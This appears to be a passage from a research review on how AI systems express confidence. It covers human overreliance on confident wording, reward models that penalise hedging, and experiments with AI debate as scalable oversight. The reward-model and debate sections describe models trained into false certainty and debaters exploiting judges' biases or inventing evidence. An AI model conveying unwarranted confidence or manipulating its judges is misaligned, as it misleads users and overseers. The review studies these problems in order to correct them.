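In further experiments, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence to match. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording had matched the model's internal confidence, to estimate what would happen if models always wrote that way. In those ratings, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. Wording that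 matches the model's confidence would still help an overseer whose task is to judge the system rather than answer the question.

Honest wording can convey only the information in the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell which particular answers are wrong, which is close to what forecasters call resolution. On realistic factual questions, published results for models' confidence signals cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With signals this weak, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent would require withholding more than half of its correct answers.

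Confident wording also means different things in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer thousands of multiple-choice exam questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing how sure they were. About 15 per cent of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39 and 49 per cent for the Llama models. All three models date from 2024, so these error rates are out of date.

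The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Participants saw hard geography questions and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65 per cent of the time. The models hedged more in Japanese, but speakers of English and Japanese relied on the Japanese replies more than on the English ones at every level of confidence.

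Rathi and colleagues multiply people's rate of reliance on strong wording by the models' error rate to estimate how often someone would rely on a confidently worded mistake. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, and it takes the error rate from exam questions but the reliance rate from geography questions. It also does not show that people relied too much on strong wording. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89 per cent of the time, while participants relied on such wording only 66 per cent of the time. Whether that is too often depends on how hard it is to look up an answer and how much harm a mistake would do.

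People relied even more on replies that expressed no level of confidence than on strongly worded ones. A model can therefore seem certain without claiming to be, and people may trust a model that states its doubts less than one that doesn't mention them.

### Three AIs that are right equally often

Numerical confidence leaves less room for interpretation and allows a cleaner comparison. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave each participant one of three AIs, all of which were right 70 per cent of the time. The AIs stated average confidences of 60, 70 and 80 per cent. Comparing the last two is like comparing forecaster A, who says 0.7, with a milder version of forecaster B.

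Participants had to say whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people got right about 65 per cent of the time without help. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They rated the AI after ten photographs, then worked through 30 more. Each of the two experiments had 126 participants. In the first, participants never learned which answers were right. In the second, they learned at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and saw the results for the first ten photographs.

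In the first experiment, only 12 of the 42 participants who had the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 who had the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought the stated confidence was about right. They had no results to check it against and could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Even results would not have helped much. Seven right answers and three wrong ones favour an accuracy of 70 per cent over 80 per cent by only 1.3 to 1.

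The table shows that the undetected errors were harmful. "Trust" means trust in the accuracy of the AI's answers, and "gain" means how much participants' accuracy improved after they saw the advice.

| AI's average confidence | Trust, no information | Trust, informed | Gain, no information | Gain, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70 per cent (calibrated) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
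| 80 per cent | 5.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Participants treated the AI's stated confidence as accurate. When its confidence averaged 60, 70 and 80 per cent, they adopted its advice 40, 57 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively. Those with the overconfident AI accepted more of its mistakes, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct answers. Both groups were about five percentage points less accurate than those with the calibrated AI, a difference of roughly one and a half photographs in 30.

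In the second experiment, about three quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly, but the experimenters had told them how it was miscalibrated. Knowing this did not help them much. Someone who learns that an AI is right 70 per cent of the time when it states 80 per cent confidence can subtract ten points and keep using it. Participants instead lost trust in the AI's answers overall, although these were right as often as before. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

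When participants had no information about the AIs' results, they trusted the calibrated and overconfident AIs about equally, although the overconfident AI influenced their answers more. When they had this information, they trusted the calibrated AI more than either of the others. Seeing that it was wrong three times in ten when it said 70 per cent did not significantly reduce their trust in it. However, participants had also read that this AI was "well-calibrated" and the others were not. They may have been responding to the label more than to the record, and users of real systems rarely get such a label.

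### When exaggerated confidence improved decisions

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating an adviser's confidence could make people more accurate. Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person had a high income. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker.

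The advice presented as AI was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. In the first round of data, people changed their answers only about half the time after receiving advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues used this data to train a model of how people respond, then searched for the change in stated confidence that would make final answers most accurate, without changing the recommended answers. The resulting adjustment greatly increased stated confidence, particularly for advice that had been close to even odds.

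The researchers tested the exaggerated advice against the original on 50 new Americans for each subject, and accuracy and confidence improved in nearly every subject. With British participants, the exaggerated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (*p* = 0.009). The improvement in confidence is weaker evidence, because they measured it with another form of the linear score.

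This probably happened because people gave the advice too little weight and the exaggeration made up for it. Suppose a participant has no idea of the answer, and the correct confidence for the advice is 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. A participant who gives the advice half the weight it deserves, on the scale of log odds, ends up at 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If the stated confidence is instead exaggerated to 94 per cent, or 16 to 1, the same participant ends up at the correct odds of 4 to 1. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave an AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, so they would need an even larger exaggeration.

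This also explains why Li and colleagues found the opposite. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, the advice on paintings was right 90 per cent of the time and participants alone were right 64 per cent of the time, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more often would help. Li and colleagues' AI was right 70 per cent of the time and their participants 65. When an adviser is barely better than the person it advises, the benefit comes from knowing when to follow the advice, and inflated confidence removes the information users need to tell. Vodrahalli and colleagues' results fit this account, since the improvements were largest for paintings and cities, where the advice was much better than the participants, and smaller for sarcasm and income, where it was only five to eight percentage points better.

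This result does not show that overconfidence is a good policy. The participants did not see results for individual questions, so they could not discover the exaggeration. The behaviour of Li and colleagues' informed participants suggests what could happen if users discovered it. The right amount of exaggeration also differs between people, and someone who takes a stated 94 per cent at face value will be badly misled. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say that it is not suitable for practical use. Still, the result means that a developer who tunes a system only to improve its users' decisions could end up with an overconfident system, even though no user asked for one.

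### An overconfident forecasting assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to predict six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Participants could consult a chatbot as they worked. One group had GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

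Average error was 24 per cent lower than in the control group for participants with the careful assistant and 28 per cent lower for those with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. Yet when the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecasts, the careful one was closer to the truth on all six questions, often by a wide margin. On the question about migrants, its forecast was 20 per cent too high, while the overconfident assistant's was 471 per cent too high.

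One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, had a large effect on the result. The correct answer was an enormous number in an unfamiliar unit, and many people answered far too low, some of whom may have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the overconfident assistant gave much higher numbers and so came closer. Without this question, error was 41 per cent lower with the careful assistant and 29 per cent lower with the overconfident one, and the difference was significant.

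Schoenegger and colleagues made that comparison after seeing the data, and six questions are too few to rank the assistants. Each assistant's users had the lower average error on three of the six. Leaving out the bitcoin question puts the careful assistant's users ahead, but leaving out the migrants question instead would put the overconfident assistant's users ahead, with an average error of about 0.63 against 0.75.

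The experiment was also a poor test of overconfidence. Participants submitted a single number for each quantity, and the researchers scored it by its distance from the truth. An assistant that gave far too narrow a range around a reasonable estimate would not have hurt its users' scores. If users had stated probabilities and been scored by the Brier rule, as in a forecasting tournament, the same false certainty would have worsened their scores. The instructions to neglect base rates also made the estimates themselves worse, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sounding too sure from the effect of being wrong.

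Both assistants may have helped mainly by discussing numbers, which gave people a starting point. The control group's chatbot would not discuss numbers, and every group had a chatbot, so the study does not show that an overconfident assistant is better than no assistant. It also does not show which assistant people would have kept using, because they made their forecasts more than five weeks before anyone knew the answers.

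## Human ratings and reward models that mark down uncertainty

Paid raters have more influence than a user who ignores a hedged answer, because developers train models on the raters' choices. If raters, or the reward models trained to imitate them, give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, training will teach a language model to stop expressing it.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

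Preference training usually starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from worked examples. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The fitting relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

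probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until this formula gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability. The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of zero means that raters would split evenly, a gap of 1 that 73 per cent would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 that 95 per cent would. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

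Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in whether they begin "I'm not sure, but", and pick the version without it 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices would score that version higher by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. The difference is small, but it applies to every answer, and the language model can gain it by leaving out a few words.

Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Under the standard form of this penalty, the language model does best if it multiplies its original odds of leaving out the hedge by e^(0.20/β). *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) started with β at 0.05 for one model and 0.01 for another. At 0.05 the multiplier is 55, so a model that hedged half its answers at the start would end up hedging fewer than 2 per cent of them. Training may stop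 before that point, but it pushes in that direction even though 45 per cent of the raters' choices favoured the hedge.

### The evidence from 2024

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, answers rarely indicated a level of certainty. With the other prompts, most of which included a request for a level of certainty, 20 per cent of answers contained an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14 per cent contained a hedge. On average, 47 per cent of the emphatic answers were wrong.

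In the GPT-3 family, two models without preference training, the original and a version further trained only on worked examples, hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The version that had also gone through preference training did the reverse.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, by scoring opening phrases such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so the model marked down emphatic confidence as well as hedging. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one would be preferred more than 99 per cent of the time.

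Leng and colleagues tested numerical statements of confidence instead of phrases. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a line stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the added lines.

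In this experiment, "high" meant a random number from 7 to 10, and "low" meant one from 0 to 3. The results therefore show that reward models rate a 9 higher than a 2, but not whether they would rate forecaster B's 95 per cent higher than forecaster A's 70 per cent.

Leng and colleagues also trained language models, so their study tests the bias's effects more directly. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

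| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8 per cent | 20.8 points |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4 per cent | 17.3 points |
| The same, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5 per cent | 22.2 points |
| With a reward model retrained on stated confidence | 77.1 per cent | 12.1 points |
| With the reward adjusted for stated confidence | 77.0 per cent | 4.6 points |

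Ordinary preference training lowered the Llama model's calibration error in nine of twelve tests, although Leng and colleagues describe a general deterioration. The model's stated confidence was already very high, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed as its answers became more accurate. But when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the biased reward model rated the replies, calibration error was higher than under ordinary training in nine of the twelve tests. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the table implies that its average stated confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from about 93 per cent before preference training to almost 100 per cent.

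The last two rows show Leng and colleagues' remedies. In one, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that had won their comparison and low confidence on answers that had lost. In the other, they left the reward model alone and changed how training used its scores:

adjusted reward = *r* + *w*(*r* − average *r*)(*s* − 0.5),

where *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence line, *s* is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *w* is a weight, which they set at 2. High confidence therefore earns a bonus on an answer that scores above average and a penalty on one that scores below.

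Both remedies reduced calibration error, but neither uses the true answer. They tie confidence to the reward model's scores or the raters' preferences, so they depend on how well either can identify correct answers. The adjusted reward is also linear in *s*, like the improper linear score. A language model therefore earns the most reward by stating 10 when its expected score is above average and 0 otherwise, so longer training could bring back false certainty. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 2 cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 15.5 to 4.6 points, but slightly lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 14.7 to 13.7.

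### Five reward models in 2026

Developers have since built much more accurate reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias persisted in four recent ones, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They also tested the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used.

The questions came from four sets covering school mathematics, exam subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. Each question had a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer was worded two ways, "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, then the hedged incorrect one, and the plain incorrect one last.

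The table shows results on GSM8K-MC, a set of multiple-choice school math problems, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised. Higher figures are better in every column.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer: before | After | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 26.7% | 46.0% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
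| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 52.1% | 25.4% | 58.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 65.8% | 47.1% | 78.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 57.2% | 35.1% | 68.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 60.2% | 26.5% | 68.1% |

Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, almost never scored a wrong answer higher for expressing doubt. It scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one in nearly three cases out of four. Across the five models and all the question sets, hedging the correct answer made a reward model an average of 22.6 percentage points less likely to choose it over the incorrect one. The older model had the smallest penalty, at 9.4 points, so general improvement in reward models had not reduced this bias.

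These rates matter for calibration because a language model that hedges when it is uncertain will hedge some right answers as well as wrong ones. Hedging raises its expected reward only if the gain on wrong answers makes up for the loss on right ones. On the mathematics questions, the four newer reward models nearly always scored the plain version higher, whether the answer was right or wrong. A language model trained on their scores would therefore get more reward by dropping the hedge, however likely its answer was to be wrong.

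The bias was weaker in some subjects. On the general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6 per cent of the time even before the correction. This result is an exception to Fein and colleagues' statement that all the models preferred wrong answers without a hedge.

### Removing the hedging signal

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, from which it calculates the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over a sample of hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that stands for hedging. If *h* is the list for a new answer and *p* is this direction, scaled to length 1, the correction replaces *h* with

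*h* − (*p*·*h*)*p*,

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*. The reward model then calculates the score from what remains. The method needs no retraining, and 500 examples were enough for most of the question sets.

Removing the reward models' reaction to the hedge showed that their scores contained some information about the answers, which the bias had hidden. Without that information, the corrected scores should have favoured neither version. On the general-knowledge questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the plain version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one in 98.8 per cent of cases when it could identify that answer and 87.2 per cent when it couldn't. After the correction, the figures were 74.3 and 23.1 per cent, so the model now tended to favour hedging when it couldn't identify the correct answer.

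The separation was much weaker in mathematics, where the same model preferred the plain correct answer 59.9 per cent of the time when it could identify that answer and 50.8 per cent when it couldn't. The correction's main side effect is that a language model trained with this reward model could learn to hedge needlessly. Before the correction, the reward model always preferred a plain correct answer to a hedged one, but afterwards it preferred the hedged answer in 40 per cent of the cases where it could identify the correct one.

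Other side effects were modest. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by 0.6 points or less for the four newer models and fell from 26.4 to 24.2 per cent for the oldest. Fein and colleagues treated any loss under five points as acceptable, which is generous given that about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. The correction also narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad answers in most of the models, in one case from 20.2 to 5.2. A smaller gap reduces the extra reward for good answers relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so developers might have to adjust β.

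Reward models' preferences about confidence labels were harder to correct than their preferences about hedging phrases. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They measured how closely this preference tracked whether the model could identify the correct answer, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The full correction raised the figure from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, probably because the Llama model's preference already contained information that the correction removed. Applying half the correction to that model left its figure at 0.35. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction separately for each reward model.

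Correcting one bias in a reward model can create the opposite bias. Older reward models favoured long answers, and the makers of newer ones chose their training data to prevent this. When Fein and colleagues tested AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics problems, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 81 per cent of the time if the correct answer was concise, but only 56 per cent if it was wordy. Training reward models not to favour confident answers could similarly lead them to favour expressions of doubt, whether or not the doubt is warranted.

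Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the scores corrected for hedging, so nobody has yet shown how the correction affects a finished system.

### Raters, data or fitting

A reward model could end up penalizing uncertainty because raters dislike hedges, because they reject hedged answers for other reasons, or because training exaggerates a slight pattern in their choices.

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and emphatic phrases in the four comparison datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, so a text with a hedge was rejected about 53 per cent of the time. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95 per cent of rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of chosen ones, so a text with one was rejected about 52 per cent of the time. When Zhou and colleagues compared the texts in pairs, hedged texts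 won less often than both plain and emphatic ones. They concluded that human raters are biased against uncertainty.

The counts alone do not establish that. The texts differed in many ways besides the hedge, and a model may hedge most when it has a poor answer. If so, even a rater who ignored hedges would reject hedged texts more often. One of the four collections is synthetic, according to its title, so its choices may not come from human raters.

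The OpenAssistant reward model favoured plain answers over hedged ones more strongly than the data it was trained on. When Fein and colleagues gave it complete answers, it preferred the plain version of a wrong answer to the hedged version in 61 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the question set. This preference is much weaker than the model's scores for opening phrases alone suggested, but still well above the 53 per cent in the data.

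Controlled comparisons between reward models and people also suggest that fitting the reward model contributes to the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or technical jargon, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority view was taken as the human preference. Four reward models judged the same pairs.

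People chose the longer version 34 per cent of the time, and the reward models chose it 60 per cent of the time. People chose the version with jargon 21 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the reward models. If these results are typical, human raters' preferences are less to blame for language models' long answers than is commonly thought.

The jargon result suggests how the difference arises. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data where only one of the two answers had jargon, raters chose that answer 54 per cent of the time. They could have been choosing it for other reasons, since experts may both use more jargon and write better answers. When the rewriting changed only the jargon, people disliked it, but the reward models had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of quality. Reward models could likewise learn to treat hedges as a sign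 of a poor answer if the two often appear together.

Hedging was not among the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, so this explanation is an inference. The nearest feature was vagueness, meaning many broad claims with little detail. On vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the human majority more than half the time, and the models scored the vague version higher in about 61 per cent of pairs. A vague answer avoids commitment without admitting doubt, so reward models seem to penalise uncertainty less when an answer conceals it than when an answer states it. The human judges of vagueness were three of the researchers, because the questions required specialist knowledge. The vague answers might have impressed ordinary raters more.

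Raters are very unlikely to be the direct source of reward models' preference for high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues point out that existing training sets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that state one, so raters had few chances to prefer a score of 9 to a score of 2. Reward models must have generalized this preference from something else. The bias became weaker when Leng and colleagues left out the instruction explaining the scale, which describes the score as confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness". This suggests that a reward model may partly treat a high score as a statement that the answer is good.

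A language model also learns some of its habits before anyone rates its answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the text that language models first learn from, and found that their frequency varies by subject. A model may therefore hedge more in some subjects simply because people who write about them do. This cannot explain the reversal that Zhou and colleagues found between earlier and later versions of GPT-3, but it makes counting hedges a poor way to measure a model's doubt.

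### Raters who know the right answer

Raters who cannot check an answer have some reason to prefer the confident one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, emphatic answers were right 53 per cent of the time and hedged ones 32 per cent, so a rater using the confidence heuristic would have chosen the better answer more often than not. But rewarding that choice trains the language model to leave out hedges, and raters can then no longer use them to tell its doubtful answers from its sound ones.

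*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. Zhou and colleagues tested how people treat confident wording when they learn the truth. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a question about a capital city and an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. They received feedback after every round. Each version of the game had 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who were not trying.

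When the AI was emphatic about every right answer and hedged every wrong one, participants made the best choice 97 per cent of the time. After about 20 rounds they relied on 99 per cent of the emphatic replies and about 1 per cent of the hedged ones. People who see how answers turn out can evidently learn to value hedges, at least when the AI hedges all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Calibrated 70 per cent estimates can't separate right from wrong this cleanly, because about 30 per cent of them turn out wrong.

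In another version, the AI was emphatic about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 81 per cent of its emphatic replies in those rounds, although only 66 per cent were right. This was sensible under the game's scoring, because relying on a reply that is right 66 per cent of the time gains 0.32 points on average and looking it up gains nothing, though Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. The remaining 30 rounds are more telling, because participants made the best choice only 86 per cent of the time even though the AI's wording was a perfect guide again. The figure was 98 per cent after an AI that had instead hedged five right answers. Confident mistakes therefore harmed later choices more than needless hedges did, as Sah and colleagues' experiments with weight estimates would suggest.

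Showing raters the truth would therefore probably reduce the bias, but would not be enough to produce calibrated answers. Suppose raters have no bias against hedging and know the right answer. They choose the plain version 80 per cent of the time when it is right and the hedged version 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If three quarters of the answers are right, the plain version wins 65 per cent of all comparisons. A reward model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones will learn only this average, and will score the plain version 0.62 higher whether or not it is right.

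A reward model that could recognise right answers would learn to score the plain version 1.39 higher than the hedged one when the answer is right, and 1.39 lower when it is wrong. A language model whose answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right would still score better on average without the hedge, because it would gain 1.39 seven times in ten and lose 1.39 three times in ten. Hedging would raise its expected score only when the answer was more likely wrong than right. Raters who choose between a plain answer and a hedged one therefore reward the language model for showing whether its confidence is above or below 50 per cent, but not for distinguishing 70 per cent from 95.

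## Lay judges of AI debates

Raters can reward a model for the right answer when they know it, but AI systems also answer questions that raters cannot check. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more than the people who judge them. One proposed solution is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who does not know the answer picks a winner. Developers can train the systems to win. The method depends on it being easier to expose a lie than to defend one, so that telling the truth is the best way to win.

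Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer the experimenter assigns. The answer is right half the time, and the judge hears no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed this procedure in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to represent a worst case of preference training, in which a system has learned to make any answer sound true.

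### Who the judges were and what they could check

Most of Michael and colleagues' 19 participants were university debaters, so their judges were not really lay people. In the main experiment, the debaters were also human, and they argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and quotations but had AI systems debate. They chose 21 of 30 paid judges, partly for the quality of their explanations.

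Later experiments are closer to lay judgment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and showed each person one short debate or consultancy. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story they had not read.

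| Study | Judges | What they could check | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters | Genuine quotations | 84 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected judges | Genuine quotations | 88 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 lay people | Cited sources | 70 per cent | 60 per cent |
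| Carro and colleagues | About 90 lay people for debate, 80 for consultancy | The arguments alone | 58 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 lay people | The arguments alone | 63 per cent if the true side spoke first, 41 if second | Not tested |

Judges did best where they could rely on genuine quotations, although those judges were also the most carefully selected and answered different questions. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

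The results from Carro and colleagues are weaker than they look. Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41 to 58 per cent, but the judges had started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With about 90 judges, luck could explain both the final 58 per cent and the gap between debate and consultancy.

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for instance by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They did not design any of the rewrites to make a debater sound more certain. The large effect of speaking order is also hard to interpret, because the true side always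 spoke first in the same two of the four stories, and those two may have been easier.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 debaters helped judges no more than GPT-4 consultants did. AI systems have since become much better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four studies with 7,218 participants, in which the human persuaders included elite debaters and professional canvassers. More persuasive systems need not mislead judges if their opponents are equally persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness made AI judges' verdicts more accurate after debate but less accurate after consultancy. Most people who consult an AI system hear only one side, as in consultancy.

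### How sure the judges were

Michael and colleagues asked judges to assign a probability to each answer and scored these probabilities with the logarithmic rule, with a small penalty for each extra round of argument. Judges learned the right answer after every debate. Even so, when they were at least 95 per cent confident after a debate between humans, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

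Khan and colleagues' judges gave probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent and tended to be underconfident after debates, but they were more likely to be right when they were more confident. After debates without questions from the judge, discarding every verdict below 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the verdicts, and 94 per cent of those were right.

Rahman and colleagues' lay judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and were overconfident, especially above 80. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. They would have scored better by giving the same confidence for every verdict. Always saying 70 per cent would have scored 0.21 after debate, and always saying 60 per cent would have scored 0.24 after consultancy.

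Carro and colleagues also used a scale from 0 to 100, but its ends meant "not at all confident" and "extremely confident", so a rating of 85 is not strictly a probability. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall.

### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

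Judges in a debate are not told which answer the AI system would have given by itself, but overseers often know it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew an AI's answer and had been told that the AI was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75 per cent. The questions concerned law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could answer them unaided.

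In the first study, 192 people stated a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 and then revised their estimate. Their final estimates were 71 per cent accurate, significantly worse than if they had always accepted the AI's original answer. Half of them also read the AI's arguments for both answers. This half did better than the others on questions the AI got wrong, but not overall, and their Brier scores were worse by 0.046. The others trusted the AI more, which improved their scores because it was usually right. When an AI is right most of the time, an overseer can score better by deferring to it than by weighing both sides, but deferring will never reveal the AI's mistakes.

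The second study gave 106 freelancers more time and better ways to check the AI's answers. They set a probability on a slider before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants may have taken support for any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion.

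The participants' final accuracy was 73 to 74 per cent, no better than that of ten people who did the research without AI. The AI's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so someone who knew this could have assigned each answer a 75 per cent probability and achieved a Brier score of 0.19 without doing any research. But that would not have shown which answers were wrong. Separate, calibrated probabilities for each answer, which the AI did not give, could have helped participants decide which answers to check most carefully.

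### A 70 per cent claim against a certain one

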